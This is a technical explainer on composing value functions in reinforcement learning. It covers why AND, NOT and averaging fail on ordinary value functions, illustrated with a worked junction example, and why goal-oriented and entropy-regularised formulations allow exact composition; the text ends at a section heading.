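# Combining value functions in reinforcement learning: why ordinary ones fail and how goal-oriented ones succeed

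## What is a value function, and what would it mean to combine two?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions in its environment bring it the most reward. What it learns often takes the form of a value function, which gives, for each situation and each action available there, the total reward the agent can still collect. Composing value functions means solving a new task by doing arithmetic on the value functions of tasks the agent already knows, such as taking the larger or smaller of two stored numbers, with no further training. With ordinary value functions, the result is not optimal in general. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) introduced a richer, goal-oriented kind for which the arithmetic is exact under certain conditions.

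### States, rewards and values

The standard mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states and a set of actions. At each step the agent observes the current state s and picks an action a. It receives a single number, the reward r(s,a), given by the reward function r, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment.

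"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on s and a, not on anything that happened earlier. This restricts what can count as a state. Farahmand (2025), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a falling ball. The ball's position and velocity together are a state, but its position alone is not, because a ball at a given height may be moving quickly or slowly.

Dynamics are deterministic when taking a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, so one s′ has probability 1 and all others have probability 0. Otherwise they are stochastic, as with a robot whose wheels sometimes slip.

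A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The return is the total reward the agent collects by following the policy. Many treatments discount later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 1 the return is a plain sum, the convention in much of the work on composing tasks. When outcomes are random, the agent aims for the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible outcomes.

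The optimal action-value function, Q*(s,a), is the best expected return the agent can get if it takes action a in state s and behaves as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state, averaged over the possible next states. With deterministic dynamics and no discounting (γ = 1), this becomes Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + max_a′ Q*(s′,a′).

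Once the agent has Q*, it can follow an optimal policy by always taking the action with the largest value in the current state. This is called acting greedily. The agent needs no look-ahead and no knowledge of the dynamics, because Q* already accounts for all the future consequences of each action.

Most of the work is in learning Q*. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, starts with arbitrary values and corrects them from experience. After each step, it moves the stored value of (s,a) a little way towards r + γ max_a′ Q(s′,a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best action stored for the next state. Under suitable conditions, the stored values converge to Q*. But Q* is specific to one reward function, so a new reward function ordinarily means starting again.

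### Goals, and tasks that share an environment

Work on composition mostly deals with problems in which the agent has to reach one of a set of goal states. An episode (one run from start to finish) ends when it does. Formally, the agent then moves from the goal into a dummy state, which it can never leave and where every reward is zero. If steps carried no penalty, a policy that never reaches a goal would have no sensible return, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues assume that the value of such a policy is unboundedly low. The best policy therefore always ends at some goal.

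Rewards on the way to a goal matter too, as a puzzle from Farahmand shows. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives 0. The agent then gets the highest return by reaching the goal as quickly as possible. If we add 1 to every reward, steps give 0 and the goal gives 1, so with γ = 1 a late arrival is worth as much as an early one. Adding the same constant to every reward can change which behavior is best because longer episodes collect the constant more often.

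Here, a task is a reward function placed on a fixed environment. All the tasks in a family share the same states, actions, dynamics and goals, where the goals are the states that end an episode. They also share the reward for every step before a goal, and differ only in the reward for reaching each goal. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2018), in *Will it Blend?*, trace this restriction to work by Emanuel Todorov in 2009. This restriction suits a robot that moves around one building and receives different destinations on different days. It excludes a pair of tasks where only one penalises crossing a wet floor, because those differ in the rewards along the way.

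In the simplest version, each goal has a high reward if it is desired in the task and a low reward if it is not. Each task can then be described by its set of desired goals, and Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* that such tasks correspond one to one with sets of goals. The two extremes are the universal task, in which every goal has the high reward, and the empty task, in which every goal has the low one.

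### OR, AND and NOT of tasks

Phrases such as "both tasks at once" are ambiguous until someone says what reward function they stand for. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that earlier work spoke of unions and intersections of tasks without defining them, though those are operations on sets. Their definitions act on the rewards, goal by goal:

- **OR**: each goal pays the larger of the amounts it pays in the two tasks.
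- **AND**: each goal pays the smaller of the two amounts.
- **NOT**: each goal pays the highest amount that any task in the family pays there, plus the lowest, minus what it pays in the task itself.

All three operations leave the reward for steps before a goal unchanged. The two tasks have the same step reward r, so the maximum and the minimum are both r, and the reflection is r + r − r = r. The new task therefore belongs to the same family as the old ones and can itself be combined with other tasks.

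With two-valued rewards, the operations match those on sets. The wanted goals of an OR task are the union of the two original tasks' wanted goals, those of an AND task are the intersection, and those of a NOT task are all the goals the original task doesn't want reached. *Towards Lifelong Reinforcement Learning Through Temporal Logics and Zero-Shot Composition* (Nangue Tasse, 2024) illustrates this with a building of four rooms, each with a goal at its centre. One task rewards ending in either of the two left rooms, and the other rewards ending in either of the two top rooms. Their AND rewards only the top-left room, and their OR rewards every room except the bottom-right. NOT of the first task rewards the two rooms on the right.

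AND asks for a single goal that satisfies both tasks, not for one task and then the other, because an episode ends at the first goal the agent reaches. Nangue Tasse contrasts picking up an object that is both blue and a box, which is an AND in this sense, with picking up a blue object and then a box. NOT is also a task with wanted goals of its own, rather than an instruction merely to keep away from something, since the agent must still end somewhere.

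Earlier researchers approximated AND by averaging the two reward functions, but this rewards goals that satisfy only one of the tasks. If the reward is 10 for a wanted goal and 0 for an unwanted one, averaging gives 5 for a goal that is wanted in only one task, and an agent might well go to that goal if it is close by. Taking the minimum gives 0 for such a goal, as AND requires.

The definitions still work when goals can have intermediate rewards, but some laws of logic no longer hold. Suppose rewards in the family of tasks range from 0 to 10, and a goal has a reward of 7 in one task. In the negated task, its reward is 3. Negating again gives back 7, as it should, but the task AND its negation gives that goal a reward of 3. In ordinary logic, this combination would be a contradiction, so the reward should be 0. If rewards are limited to two values, the tasks obey all the laws of Boolean algebra,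 the algebra of true and false.

### What exact composition demands

So far the operations have acted on reward functions, but an agent given only a new reward function still does not know how to behave. Exact composition means computing the optimal value function of the combined task, for every action in every state, using only the stored value functions of the original tasks. This must work for any tasks in the family. The agent is not allowed to learn from further steps in the environment. It is also not allowed to plan by solving the Bellman equation again with a model of the dynamics, because an agent with a good model could solve any new task that way without the old solutions.

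The obvious way to combine value functions is to apply the same operations to the values that the definitions apply to the rewards. OR takes the larger of the two values, AND takes the smaller, and NOT reflects a value between an upper and a lower bound, which are the value functions of the universal and empty tasks. Whether this gives the correct values depends on what the stored functions contain.

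Combining value functions fits a general formula in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025). "Zero-shot" means the agent solves a new task without training on it. The paper writes such methods as Q* = F(μ, r), where μ is what the agent has stored, r is the new task's reward function, and F is the rule that turns the two into values. In exact composition, μ consists of fully trained value functions, and r is given as a logical formula over the tasks they were trained on.

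Accurate values matter when a composed value function will be combined again. A greedy agent needs only the correct top-ranked action, so a function that is wrong by 3 everywhere can still produce perfect behaviour. But a formula such as "task 1 or task 2 but not both" combines the results of other combinations, and the maximum or minimum of two functions with unknown errors can rank the wrong action first, even if each function ranked the actions correctly by itself.

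### Why anyone wants it

Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that learning a task from scratch usually takes millions of samples, or steps of experience in the environment. On a physical robot, each step takes time and wears out parts. If composition worked, an agent that had learned a few tasks could do many more without further learning. Two tasks sort the goals into four classes, which are those wanted in both tasks, only in the first, only in the second, or in neither. A logical formula can include or leave out each class, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible tasks. With K learned tasks there are 2^K classes and 2^(2^K) possible tasks, so three learned tasks give 256 and four give 65,536. These are upper limits, because a class with no goals in it adds no new tasks. In *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019) wrote that it was generally unclear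 how to compose skills in a principled way.

### The junction example

A very small environment is enough to try every method on. The agent starts at a junction with two actions. Action a leads to a room from which the agent can reach either goal A or goal B in one step, so both are two steps from the start. Action b leads into a corridor with goal C at the far end, four steps from the start. The agent cannot go back from the room or the corridor. The dynamics are deterministic, each step gives a reward of −1, and there is no discounting. Reaching a wanted goal gives a reward of 10, and reaching an unwanted goal gives 0.

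In task 1 the wanted goals are A and C. In task 2 they are B and C. The definitions above then fix what each goal pays in the combined tasks:

| Task | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Task 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 OR 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 AND 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| NOT 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The ordinary value function of task 1 is easiest to find by working backwards from the goals. Each step gives a reward of −1. In the room, stepping to A also earns 10, so its value is 9. Stepping to B earns nothing more, so its value is −1. The room's value is the larger of the two, 9. Action a at the start takes the agent to that room in one step, so by the Bellman equation Q₁*(start, a) = −1 + 9 = 8. Action b commits the agent to four steps and then a reward of 10, so Q₁*(start, b) = −4 + 10 = 6.

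Task 2 swaps the values of goals A and B, so stepping to B is now worth 9 and stepping to A is worth −1. The better of the two is still worth 9, and the corridor to C is unchanged, so Q₂*(start, a) = 8 and Q₂*(start, b) = 6, the same as in task 1.

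## Why does combining ordinary value functions fail?

At the start of the junction example, tasks 1 and 2 have the same ordinary values: 8 for action a and 6 for action b. But the 8 comes from going on to goal A in task 1 and to goal B in task 2. Arithmetic on the two numbers can't account for this difference, so it gives wrong answers for AND, NOT and averages.

### Only the best goal counts

With deterministic dynamics and no discounting, an ordinary value is a maximum over goals:

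Q*(s,a) = max_g [ d(s,a,g) + R(g) ]

Here R(g) is the reward for reaching goal g in the task, and d(s,a,g) is the highest total step reward on any route that begins with action a in state s and ends at g. The maximum excludes goals that the agent can no longer reach after taking action a. At the junction, Q₁*(start, a) is the larger of −2 + 10 (for A) and −2 + 0 (for B), which is 8. The value function stores the 8, but not the −2 or the fact that the 8 came from A.

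Nangue Tasse and colleagues consider two tasks that each have several wanted goals and share at least one. To solve the AND of these tasks, the agent must reach a shared goal. But an ordinary value function gives the value of each state only with respect to the nearest goal. If neither task's nearest wanted goal is shared, they argue, the agent has no information about the shared goal, so solving AND without further learning is "impossible in general".

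The agent prefers the nearest wanted goal when every step has the same penalty and every wanted goal gives the same reward. Otherwise, it prefers the goal with the highest total reward after step penalties. If C gave a reward of 13 in task 1 instead of 10, action b would be worth 9 and the agent would prefer C to the nearer goal A.

A function that has a separate value for each action can keep some information about the common goal, so "no information" is slightly too strong. Action b at the junction leads only to C, so its stored value of 6 is the value of reaching C. Information about the common goal is lost completely only when the same action also leads to a better goal. If a two-step passage also led from the room to C, going to C through the room would take three steps and be worth 7, so action a would be the right choice for AND. The stored values at the start would still be 8 and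 6, because A and B are closer than C, so an agent that looked only at those values could not tell whether the passage existed.

*A Task Algebra For Agents In Reinforcement Learning*, a master's thesis by Nangue Tasse (2020), explains that to collect the nearest blue square, an agent would need to consider all the objects around it, identify which are both blue and square, and compare their distances. But an agent trained to collect anything blue can do so perfectly using only the value of the best blue object.

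### AND, averages and NOT at the junction

The table below compares the values the arithmetic gives at the start with the true optimal values of the combined task. Each pair lists the value of action a, then that of action b.

| Combined task | Arithmetic on stored values | True values | Action chosen | Return | Best possible return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 AND 2 (minimum) | 8, 6 | −2, 6 | a | −2 | 6 |
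| Average of 1 and 2 | 8, 6 | 3, 6 | a | 3 | 6 |
| NOT "reach A" (reflection) | −2, 6 | 8, 6 | b | 6 | 8 |

Action a has a value of 8 in both tasks and action b has a value of 6 in both. Taking the minimum for AND therefore gives 8 for a and 6 for b, so a greedy agent takes action a. But only C is rewarded in the AND task, and action a leads to a room with two unrewarded goals and no way back. The agent ends with −2 instead of the 6 it would have received by taking action b.

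Averaging the two value functions also gives 8 and 6, so the agent again takes action a. This is the wrong action even for the averaged reward, where averaging value functions is a more natural guess at the solution than it is for the AND task. With the averaged reward, A and B give 5 each and C gives 10. Action a earns −2 + 5 = 3, while action b would have earned 6.

NOT fails, for example, on a task in which only A pays 10. At the start, this task's values are 8 for action a and −4 for action b. The corresponding values are 8 and 6 for the universal task, and −2 and −4 for the empty task. The reflection adds the universal and empty values and subtracts the task's own, which gives 8 − 2 − 8 = −2 for action a and 6 − 4 + 4 = 6 for action b. The agent therefore goes to C and earns 6. It could have earned 8 by taking a and then stepping to B, which is also a wanted goal in the negated task.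 The stored 8 for action a came from A, but subtracting it lowers the value of a as a whole, even though a also leads to B.

In all three cases, the composed values are wrong only at the start. In the room, task 1 has the values 9 for stepping to A and −1 for stepping to B, and task 2 has the reverse. The minimum is −1 for both steps, which is correct for AND, and the average is 4 for both, which is correct for the averaged task. These values are correct because each step from the room leads to only one goal, so both tasks' values for a step refer to the same goal. But the agent can no longer reach C once it is in the room.

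A door from the room back to the start would make things worse, because the agent would never reach a goal. Going back would be worth −1 + 8 = 7 in both tasks, so the minimum would also be 7. In the room, 7 is greater than −1, so the agent would return to the start. At the start, 8 is greater than 6, so it would enter the room again. It would go back and forth forever, losing 1 at every step. The averaged values (4, 4 and 7 in the room) would produce the same loop.

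Van Niekerk and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a video game in which an agent collects objects of two shapes and three colours. They trained one network to collect blue objects and another to collect squares, then averaged the two value functions to get an agent that would collect the blue square. Their plots of the averaged function show local optima, which are peaks lower than the highest one. They called the agent's behaviour near beige squares suboptimal but sensible, and judged the average a good approximation overall. The error can therefore be small in practice, although the method doesn't guarantee it.

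Averaging works less well when it is repeated. In his thesis, Nangue Tasse takes four tasks on a plane, in which the agent has to go to the left, right, bottom or top. He averages the rewards for left and bottom, then those for top and right, and then averages the two results. This leaves all the goals with nearly the same reward, because a place that scores well on "left" scores badly on "right", and likewise for top and bottom. Taking the minimum at each step instead preserves the meaning of AND.

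### Would a cleverer formula work?

No formula can always give the right combined value if it uses only the stored values in the current state. This is true of the minimum, the average and the reflection, and also of a weighted average, a product, or a small neural network trained on examples.

Suppose we keep the same junction but change one of the tasks, so that the wanted goals are A and C in both. The stored values at the start are still 8 and 6 for each task. But action a now leads to a goal that is wanted in both tasks, and it is the right choice for AND, with a true value of 8. With the original tasks, its true value was −2. The formula receives the same inputs in both cases, so it must give the same output, which can't be both 8 and −2. It can't even rank the actions correctly in both cases, because b is better with the original tasks and a is better with the new ones.

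The example also works with two different tasks. If the second task's goals are A, B and C, its values at the start are still 8 and 6, and the AND of the two tasks still has A and C as its goals.

The same trick works for NOT, with only one stored task:

| Wanted goals in the stored tasks | Stored values at the start | Combined task | True values | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C and B, C | 8, 6 and 8, 6 | AND, which wants C | −2, 6 | b |
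| A, C and A, B, C | 8, 6 and 8, 6 | AND, which wants A, C | 8, 6 | a |
| A | 8, −4 | NOT, which wants B, C | 8, 6 | a |
| A, B | 8, −4 | NOT, which wants C | −2, 6 | b |

The first two rows also show that combining ordinary value functions fails for averages. Averaging the first pair of tasks gives a reward of 5 at A, so action a has a value of 3. Averaging the second pair gives a reward of 10 at A, so action a has a value of 8.

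Extra inputs to the formula help only if they differ between the two cases. Adding the values of every action in the state doesn't help, because those values are the same in both cases. Adding the values of the universal and empty tasks doesn't help either, because they depend only on the environment and the two reward levels. The stored functions do differ in the room, where the second task in each pair gives different values for stepping to B or to A. But a formula that works state by state doesn't use those values when the agent is at the start.

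OR has no such pair of cases when the dynamics are deterministic, because the maximum of the stored values is then always correct.

### What the literature proves

Papers in this literature often claim that ordinary value functions don't combine, but proofs are harder to find. Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2021) built an agent that carries out instructions such as "pick up the red ball". In their paper, *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Compositional Policies*, they write that regular value functions "cannot in general be optimally combined" to produce the desired behaviour, and cite Todorov's 2009 paper and the 2019 paper by van Niekerk and colleagues.

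Both of those papers are mainly about cases where combination succeeds. In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov proves that it works for a particular class of control problems. For other problems, he says only that it is "unclear" what can be composed, or how, with a guarantee that the result is optimal. Van Niekerk and colleagues prove that OR is exact when the dynamics are deterministic, and give a counterexample for OR when actions have random outcomes. For AND, they state without proof that averaging will not in general give an optimal policy, and they point to the local optima. Their result for approximate AND comes from work on a modified form of reinforcement learning, and in their slides they call its extension to the ordinary form a conjecture.

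The nearest-goal argument of Nangue Tasse and colleagues is also stated only in words, with no worked counterexample. It has still become the standard explanation, and Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof repeated it in 2026. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023) make a broader claim in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*. They allow any rewards and any shared dynamics, and say it is "not generally possible" to solve a combined task from the solutions of the original tasks alone.

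The junction example and the argument from identical numbers don't come from any of these papers. But both are short enough to check by hand, and one counterexample is enough to show that something is impossible in general. They prove less than some of the wording above implies. They rule out formulas that combine the stored values state by state for AND, NOT and averages, but they don't show that the stored functions as a whole lack the information needed to solve the combined task.

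### The errors have a direction

Although the arithmetic gives wrong values, we can say on which side of the true value it falls:

- **AND**: the true value is at most the minimum of the stored values.
- **OR**: the true value is at least the maximum of the stored values.
- **Averaged task**: the true value is at most the average of the stored values.
- **NOT**: the true value is at least the reflection of the stored value, if goals have only two possible rewards.

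The AND task never gives more reward than either original task, at any goal or on any step. So no policy can get a higher return in the AND task than in either original, and the best return in the AND task is at most the smaller of the two originals' best returns. The OR task never gives less reward than either original, so the best policy for either one gets at least as high a return in the OR task, and the best return there is at least the larger of the two.

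In the averaged task, every policy earns the average of its returns in the two original tasks. Neither return can exceed the optimal value of its own task, so the optimal value of the averaged task is at most the average of the two optimal values. It equals that average only if a single policy is optimal in both tasks from the given state and action. No such policy exists after action a at the junction, because the agent must go to A to be optimal in task 1 and to B to be optimal in task 2.

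The argument for NOT takes one more step. Within the universal task, all goals give the same reward, and the same is true within the empty task, so the route that loses the least reward on the way to a goal is optimal in both. In the negated task, that route's return equals its return in the universal task, plus its return in the empty task, minus its return in the original task. The first two are optimal values, and the third is at most the original task's optimal value. So the route's return is at least the reflection, and therefore so is the negated task's optimal value.

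Adamczyk and colleagues prove the first three inequalities for discounted tasks with arbitrary rewards, including for weighted sums with any non-negative weights. They define NOT differently, as replacing every reward r with −r. This turns step penalties into bonuses, so the resulting task would fall outside the family considered here. The inequality still has the same direction, with the true value at least −Q*.

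Their proof also shows where the error comes from. It computes value functions by starting with only the immediate reward and then applying the Bellman equation again and again, so that each round looks one step further ahead. In the first round there is no error at all, because the combined reward is by definition the minimum (or maximum, or average) of the original rewards. Every later round includes a maximum over the next action, and this is where a gap can open. For AND after action a at the junction, the two calculations are:

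True value: −1 + max{ min(9, −1), min(−1, 9) } = −1 + (−1) = −2

Minimum of stored values: −1 + min{ max(9, −1), max(−1, 9) } = −1 + 9 = 8

Both expressions contain the values of stepping to A and to B in the two tasks, and they differ only in the order of max and min. For the true value, the agent picks one next step and gets the lower of that step's two values. The stored values already assume the best next step for each task separately, and the minimum is taken afterwards. The second result is never lower than the first, and it is higher when the tasks have different best next steps and neither step reaches that minimum in both tasks.

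Averaging has the same problem, because the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maximums. Averaging would be exact if both value functions described the same fixed policy instead of each task's best policy, because the equation would then contain no maximum. OR avoids the problem because the order of two nested maximums doesn't matter. Random outcomes would add a separate error, because the Bellman equation would then average over next states, and switching the order of that average and a maximum or minimum can change the result.

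These inequalities can rule out actions. If the minimum of the stored values for one action were 4, and the agent knew another action was worth 6 in the AND task, it could discard the first action without further learning. This doesn't help at the junction, because the upper limit for action a is 8.

Combining ordinary value functions also tends to fail when a formula has several operations. One example is "task 1 or task 2 but not both", for which A and B are the desired outcomes at the junction. At the start, the true values are 8 for action a and −4 for the other action. The arithmetic computes OR (8 and 6), then AND (8 and 6), reflects the AND to get −2 and −4, and takes the minimum with OR, which gives −2 and −4. The agent picks action a and does well, but its value for that action is 10 too low. In other environments the final value could be too high, because the reflection step tends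 to make values too low and the minimum step tends to make them too high. We can't tell which error will be larger without solving the task.

### What the stored functions still contain

The information missing at the start exists elsewhere in the same functions. Van Niekerk and colleagues note in the proof of their OR result that the optimal value at a goal state is that goal's reward in the task. In the junction example, the last step to A has a value of 9 in task 1, and adding back the step penalty of 1 gives A's reward of 10.

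This works for every reward, and not only at goals, if the agent knows the dynamics. Rearranging the Bellman equation for the deterministic, undiscounted case gives

r(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − max_a′ Q*(s′,a′)

so anyone with a complete value function and a map of which state follows which can recover the complete reward function. From the two recovered reward functions they can compute the AND rewards, goal by goal, and then solve the resulting task from scratch. The answer will be optimal. But this is planning, which exact composition excludes, and an agent trained by Q-learning usually has no model of the dynamics to plan with.

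Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023) point out in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds on the Value Function* that any estimate of a value function is the optimal value function of some task, given a suitable reward function. The minimum of the stored functions at the junction must therefore be optimal for some task, and the same rearranged equation gives that task's rewards. They match the rewards of the AND task except for the step from the start into the room, where the reward is 8 − (−1) = 9 instead of −1. The greedy agent is therefore acting optimally for a task with a bonus of 10 for entering the room, which neither of the original tasks has.

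The same paper gives a formula for repairing a composed function, for any way of combining the tasks. Let V(s) be the largest composed value in state s. Define a new reward

κ(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward of the combined task. This measures how far V(s) is from the sum of one real step and the composed value of the state it leads to. If K* is the optimal value function for the reward κ, then the true value of the combined task is V(s) + K*(s,a).

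At the start of the junction, V is 8. Action a gives a reward of −1 and leads to the room, where V is −1, so κ is −1 − 1 − 8 = −10. Action b gives a reward of −1 and leads to the first state of the corridor, where V is 7, so κ is −1 + 7 − 8 = −2. Everywhere else κ is 0, so K* at the start is −10 for action a and −2 for action b. Adding these to 8 gives −2 and 6, the correct values for AND.

The repair is exact, but K* is the solution of a new task with its own reward function. Computing K* takes two subtractions in the junction example. In a larger environment, the agent would have to learn K* from experience or compute it by planning, just as it would to solve the combined task directly.

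## When can ordinary value functions be combined exactly?

In some problems, ordinary value functions can be combined exactly, without correction. *Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009) described a class of control problems in which the exponentials of the optimal values obey a linear equation. Weighted sums of solutions to a linear equation are also solutions, so a weighted sum of the exponentials from old problems gives the exact solution of a new one. Van Niekerk and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, where it leads to solving OR by taking the plain maximum of the old value functions.

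### Todorov's linear equation

Todorov works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so v(s) is the lowest expected total cost from state s to the end of the episode. The agent has no list of actions to pick from. Instead it chooses the probability u(s′|s) of moving to each next state. If it does nothing, the system follows its passive dynamics p(s′|s), which might be a random walk. Each step costs

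q(s) + KL(u‖p), where KL(u‖p) = Σ_s′ u(s′|s) log[ u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ]

Here q(s) is the cost of being in state s, and the second term penalizes control. This term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero if the agent leaves the passive dynamics unchanged. The agent can't give any probability to a move that is impossible under the passive dynamics, so it can't jump straight to a goal.

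Todorov's smallest example is a coin toss in which heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The passive dynamics are a fair coin, and the agent can bias it by incurring a control cost. Leaving the coin alone gives an average cost of 0.5. Forcing tails every time has a control cost of log 2, about 0.69, which is worse. The best choice is to lower the probability of heads to 0.27, for a total cost of about 0.38.

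The Bellman equation for this class is

v(s) = q(s) + min_u Σ_s′ u(s′|s) [ log( u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ) + v(s′) ]

Todorov defines the desirability of a state as z(s) = exp(−v(s)), which is large where the remaining cost is small. The minimum occurs when u(s′|s) is proportional to p(s′|s) z(s′), so the best policy takes the passive dynamics and tilts them towards desirable states. Substituting this policy and taking exponentials gives

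z(s) = exp(−q(s)) Σ_s′ p(s′|s) z(s′)

The equation no longer contains a minimum over the agent's choices. Its right-hand side only multiplies the unknown values of z by fixed numbers and adds the results, so the equation is linear.

Todorov draws the consequence for composition in the other 2009 paper. Take several problems with the same passive dynamics, state costs and goals, which differ only in the final cost f_k(g) of ending at each goal. If a new problem's final cost f satisfies

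exp(−f(g)) = Σ_k w_k exp(−f_k(g)) at every goal g,

then z(s) = Σ_k w_k z_k(s) in every state. The two sides agree at the goals and obey the same linear equation everywhere else, and that equation has only one solution for given values at the goals. For ordinary value functions, the gap opened because the Bellman equation contains a maximum over the next action. This equation has no maximum to cause one.

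The best policy for the new problem is a mixture of the old policies. In state s, policy k gets a share proportional to w_k z_k(s), so policies that can finish from s with less total penalty count more. Todorov tried this on a simulated two-joint arm with about 20 million discrete states, mixing the controllers for two targets. The combined controller moved the hand to one target or the other depending on where the hand started, and could switch targets midway if something disturbed it.

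### Why the passive dynamics may be random

Composition is exact even for a random walk because the agent controls the randomness. It can make any possible move more or less likely, and can prevent any random outcome, by accepting a KL penalty. The linear equation then averages z over next states, with p as the fixed weights.

Ordinary random outcomes are different because an agent has to accept them. A robot whose wheels slip one time in ten can choose where to drive, but it usually can't choose to slip less often. Its Bellman equation averages v over these outcomes, and the exponential of an average is not the average of the exponentials, so exponentiating does not make the equation linear. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, say the key restriction of the class is that the noise and the controls must act on the system in the same way.

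Ordinary problems can still be approximated by problems in this class. Todorov gives a method for finding passive dynamics and state costs that reproduce the costs of a problem's actions. On a machine-repair problem with 100 states, the resulting policy was 0.9% worse than the optimal one, while a random policy was 64% worse.

### Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning

Todorov's approach to composition also needs the passive dynamics in advance, as a table with a row and a column for every state. *Hierarchy Through Composition with Multitask LMDPs* used the approach to perform blends of several learned tasks at once (an LMDP is a linearly solvable Markov decision process, Todorov's class). Such a table is infeasible for an agent that observes its environment through a camera. Van Niekerk and colleagues wanted composition to work for agents that learn from camera images without a model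 of the dynamics.

They used entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, in which the agent picks ordinary actions but receives a penalty for departing from a reference policy π̄, such as one that chooses actions uniformly at random. The expected reward for a step is the usual one minus τ KL(π‖π̄), where π is the agent's policy and the temperature τ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty makes the best policy random. In an example from van Niekerk and colleagues' workshop paper, an agent has two actions, each with a reward of −1. Right takes it to the goal and Left leaves it where it is. In ordinary reinforcement learning, it should always go right, for a return of −1. With τ = 1 and a reference policy that flips a fair coin, always going right also incurs a penalty of log 2, for a total of −1.69. Solving the example gives a best policy that goes left 18% of the time, for a total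 of −1.49, because the extra steps lower the total by less than the smaller penalty raises it.

With deterministic dynamics, choosing an action is the same as choosing the next state, so the reference policy takes the place of Todorov's passive dynamics. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* starts from the same assumption in its model of how animals and people plan. The Bellman equation becomes

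Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + τ log Σ_a′ π̄(a′|s′) exp( Q(s′,a′)/τ )

where s′ is the state that action a leads to. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials is a soft maximum: it is close to the largest value, but the other values still have some influence. Van Niekerk and colleagues then define a desirability for each state and action, Z(s,a) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ), and the equation turns into

Z(s,a) = exp( r(s,a)/τ ) Σ_a′ π̄(a′|s′) Z(s′,a′)

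The right-hand side defines an operator, a rule that takes one function Z and returns another. The operator is linear, meaning that applying it to a weighted sum of functions gives the same weighted sum of the results. It is the same for every task in the family, because the tasks share their step rewards, dynamics and reference policy and differ only in the values at the goals.

The composition theorem follows as it did for Todorov. Let R_k(g) be the reward for goal g in task k, and let the weights w_k be non-negative and add up to 1. If the new task's goal rewards are

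R(g) = τ log Σ_k w_k exp( R_k(g)/τ )

then its optimal values are

Q(s,a) = τ log Σ_k w_k exp( Q_k(s,a)/τ )

for every action in every state. This rule is called the weighted log-sum-exp. It needs nothing but the stored values for the current state and action.

Adamczyk, Tiomkin and Kulkarni (2023), in *Leveraging Prior Knowledge in Reinforcement Learning via Double-Sided Bounds*, gave a new proof and showed that the weights need not add up to 1. Doubling all the weights adds τ log 2 to the reward for every goal, and since each episode ends at exactly one goal, it adds the same amount to every value. Their proof also shows that few rules can be exact. At a goal, the value is the goal's reward, so any rule that is exact there must combine values the same way the task combines rewards. Most ways of combining rewards then fail in the states before the goal. The log-sum-exp works there because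 the linear equation preserves it at each step back from the goal.

### Lowering the temperature

Suppose two tasks have stored values of 8 and 6 for the same action. With equal weights and τ = 1, the combined value is log(½e⁸ + ½e⁶), or about 7.43. At τ = 0.1 it is about 7.93. The table also gives the result when the task with the larger value has a weight of only 0.1:

| Temperature τ | Equal weights | Weight 0.1 on 8, 0.9 on 6 |
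|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.05 | 6.22 |
| 1 | 7.43 | 6.49 |
| 0.1 | 7.93 | 7.77 |
| 0.01 | 7.99 | 7.98 |

At high temperatures the result is close to the weighted average of the two values, which is 7 in the first column and 6.2 in the second. At low temperatures it approaches 8 in both. Taking the larger value out of the logarithm shows why:

τ log( ½e^(8/τ) + ½e^(6/τ) ) = 8 + τ log( ½ + ½e^(−2/τ) )

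The logarithm on the right always lies between log ½ and 0, so its product with τ goes to 0 as τ does. The same is true for any other positive weight on the larger value, which only replaces log ½ with a different constant. In the limit, the rule is a plain maximum regardless of the weights.

The stored values also change with the temperature, though the table holds them fixed. Van Niekerk and colleagues prove that these values rise towards the ordinary optimal values as τ falls to zero, because the penalty can only reduce reward and its effect vanishes. In this limit, the goal rewards of the combined task become the maximum of the original rewards, which is the definition of OR. So the maximum of two ordinary value functions is the optimal value function of the OR task.

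The weights let an agent treat one task as more important than another, but only at a temperature high enough to make its behaviour noticeably random.

Low temperatures also cause numerical trouble. Todorov computed the shortest path lengths in a map of 190,914 internet routers by setting the step cost high relative to the control cost, which amounts to lowering the temperature. With a step cost of 40, rounding down gave every length correctly. But the desirability shrinks by a factor of about e⁴⁰ with every step, and if the step cost is too high, the computer rounds some desirabilities to zero.

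### A direct proof for OR

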